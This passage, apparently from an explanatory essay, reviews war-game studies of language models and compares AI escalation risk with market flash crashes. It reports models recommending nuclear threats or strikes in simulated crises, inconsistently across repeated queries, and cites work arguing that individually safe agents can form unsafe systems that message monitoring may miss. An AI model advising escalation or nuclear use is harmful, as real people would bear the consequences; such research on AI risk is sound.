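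Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. The researchers used a setting that lets answers vary at random, so a more restrictive setting might have produced more consistent answers. But if military advisers used a model in this way, one safe answer in testing would be weak evidence that the next would be safe. The models also chose nuclear threats or strikes more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 per cent).

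Escalation over time is not unique to machines. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), human participants as well as models generally chose more severe actions in the second round of a simulated crisis than in the first. All these experiments also used models that developers have since replaced. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) studies how models respond to conditions that matter in theories of war, but it does not claim that the models behave as states or their leaders would.

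No war game with language models appears to have varied whether players could undo their moves. Payne varied the stakes and the deadlines, while Jensen and colleagues varied the country and the wording. Researchers could test reversibility without much difficulty. *Revisable by Design* (2026) already sorts the actions of software agents by whether they can be undone. Reading a file leaves nothing to reverse because it changes nothing in the outside world. An action counts as reversible if another action can restore the world exactly. Researchers could apply this distinction to the accidents in Payne's game by letting players in half the matches cancel an accident before the opponent replied. If those matches escalated less, the difference would give a first estimate of how much the power to cancel reduces escalation in a crisis. The test could also show whether players took more risks once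 they had that power.

### Which market findings carry over?

| Finding from markets | Does it apply to rival states? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that work well alone can fail together | Yes | Rivals conceal their systems and try to provoke mistakes |
| A pause in one place sends activity elsewhere | Partly | Troops cannot move as fast as orders, but missiles and cyber attacks can |
| Prices recover quickly | No | A low price attracts buyers, while an attack invites retaliation |
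| Losses have a limit | For some weapons | A small weapon can do only so much damage, but a nuclear one can destroy a city |

The most reliable finding is that programs can fail together. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents which are safe individually can form an unsafe system, and that watching their messages may not reveal the danger. In war, armies also have a motive to make their systems harder to predict, because, as Leys points out, a more adaptable enemy could easily defeat a perfectly predictable weapon. But the flash crash deepened a fall that had already begun, so it is better evidence that AI could worsen a crisis than that it could start one in peacetime.

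The effect of a local pause depends on how quickly activity can move elsewhere. Traders can send an order to another venue in a fraction of a second. An army that agrees to a ceasefire on one part of a border needs days to move its tanks to another, so a local truce can work better than a local trading halt. This advantage disappears with missiles and cyber attacks. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law warns that people who step in may make matters worse by adding uncertainty to an already unstable exchange between machines.

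Of the market findings, rapid recovery carries over least well to rival states. When a $40 share falls to $20, strangers can make money by buying it, and their purchases push the price back up without any need for forgiveness. But a country that has just lost an airbase has a reason to hit back, which escalates the crisis. In Payne's games, opponents backed down after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and other nuclear actions, and after only 18 per cent of those that reached tactical nuclear use or went beyond it. Real governments can do better by deciding to stop, as India and Pakistan did after four days of fighting in 2025.

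How far losses can be limited depends on the weapon. A trading firm's owners can lose no more than they invested, and a faulty missile battery can fire only the missiles it holds. Scharre warns, however, that a single flaw could make every battery misfire at once if they all run the same software. Governments can set tighter limits by giving automated systems fewer missiles, shorter ranges or smaller warheads, much as CME caps the size of an order. These limits work for drones and air defences but not for nuclear weapons, because even one launch would be too many.
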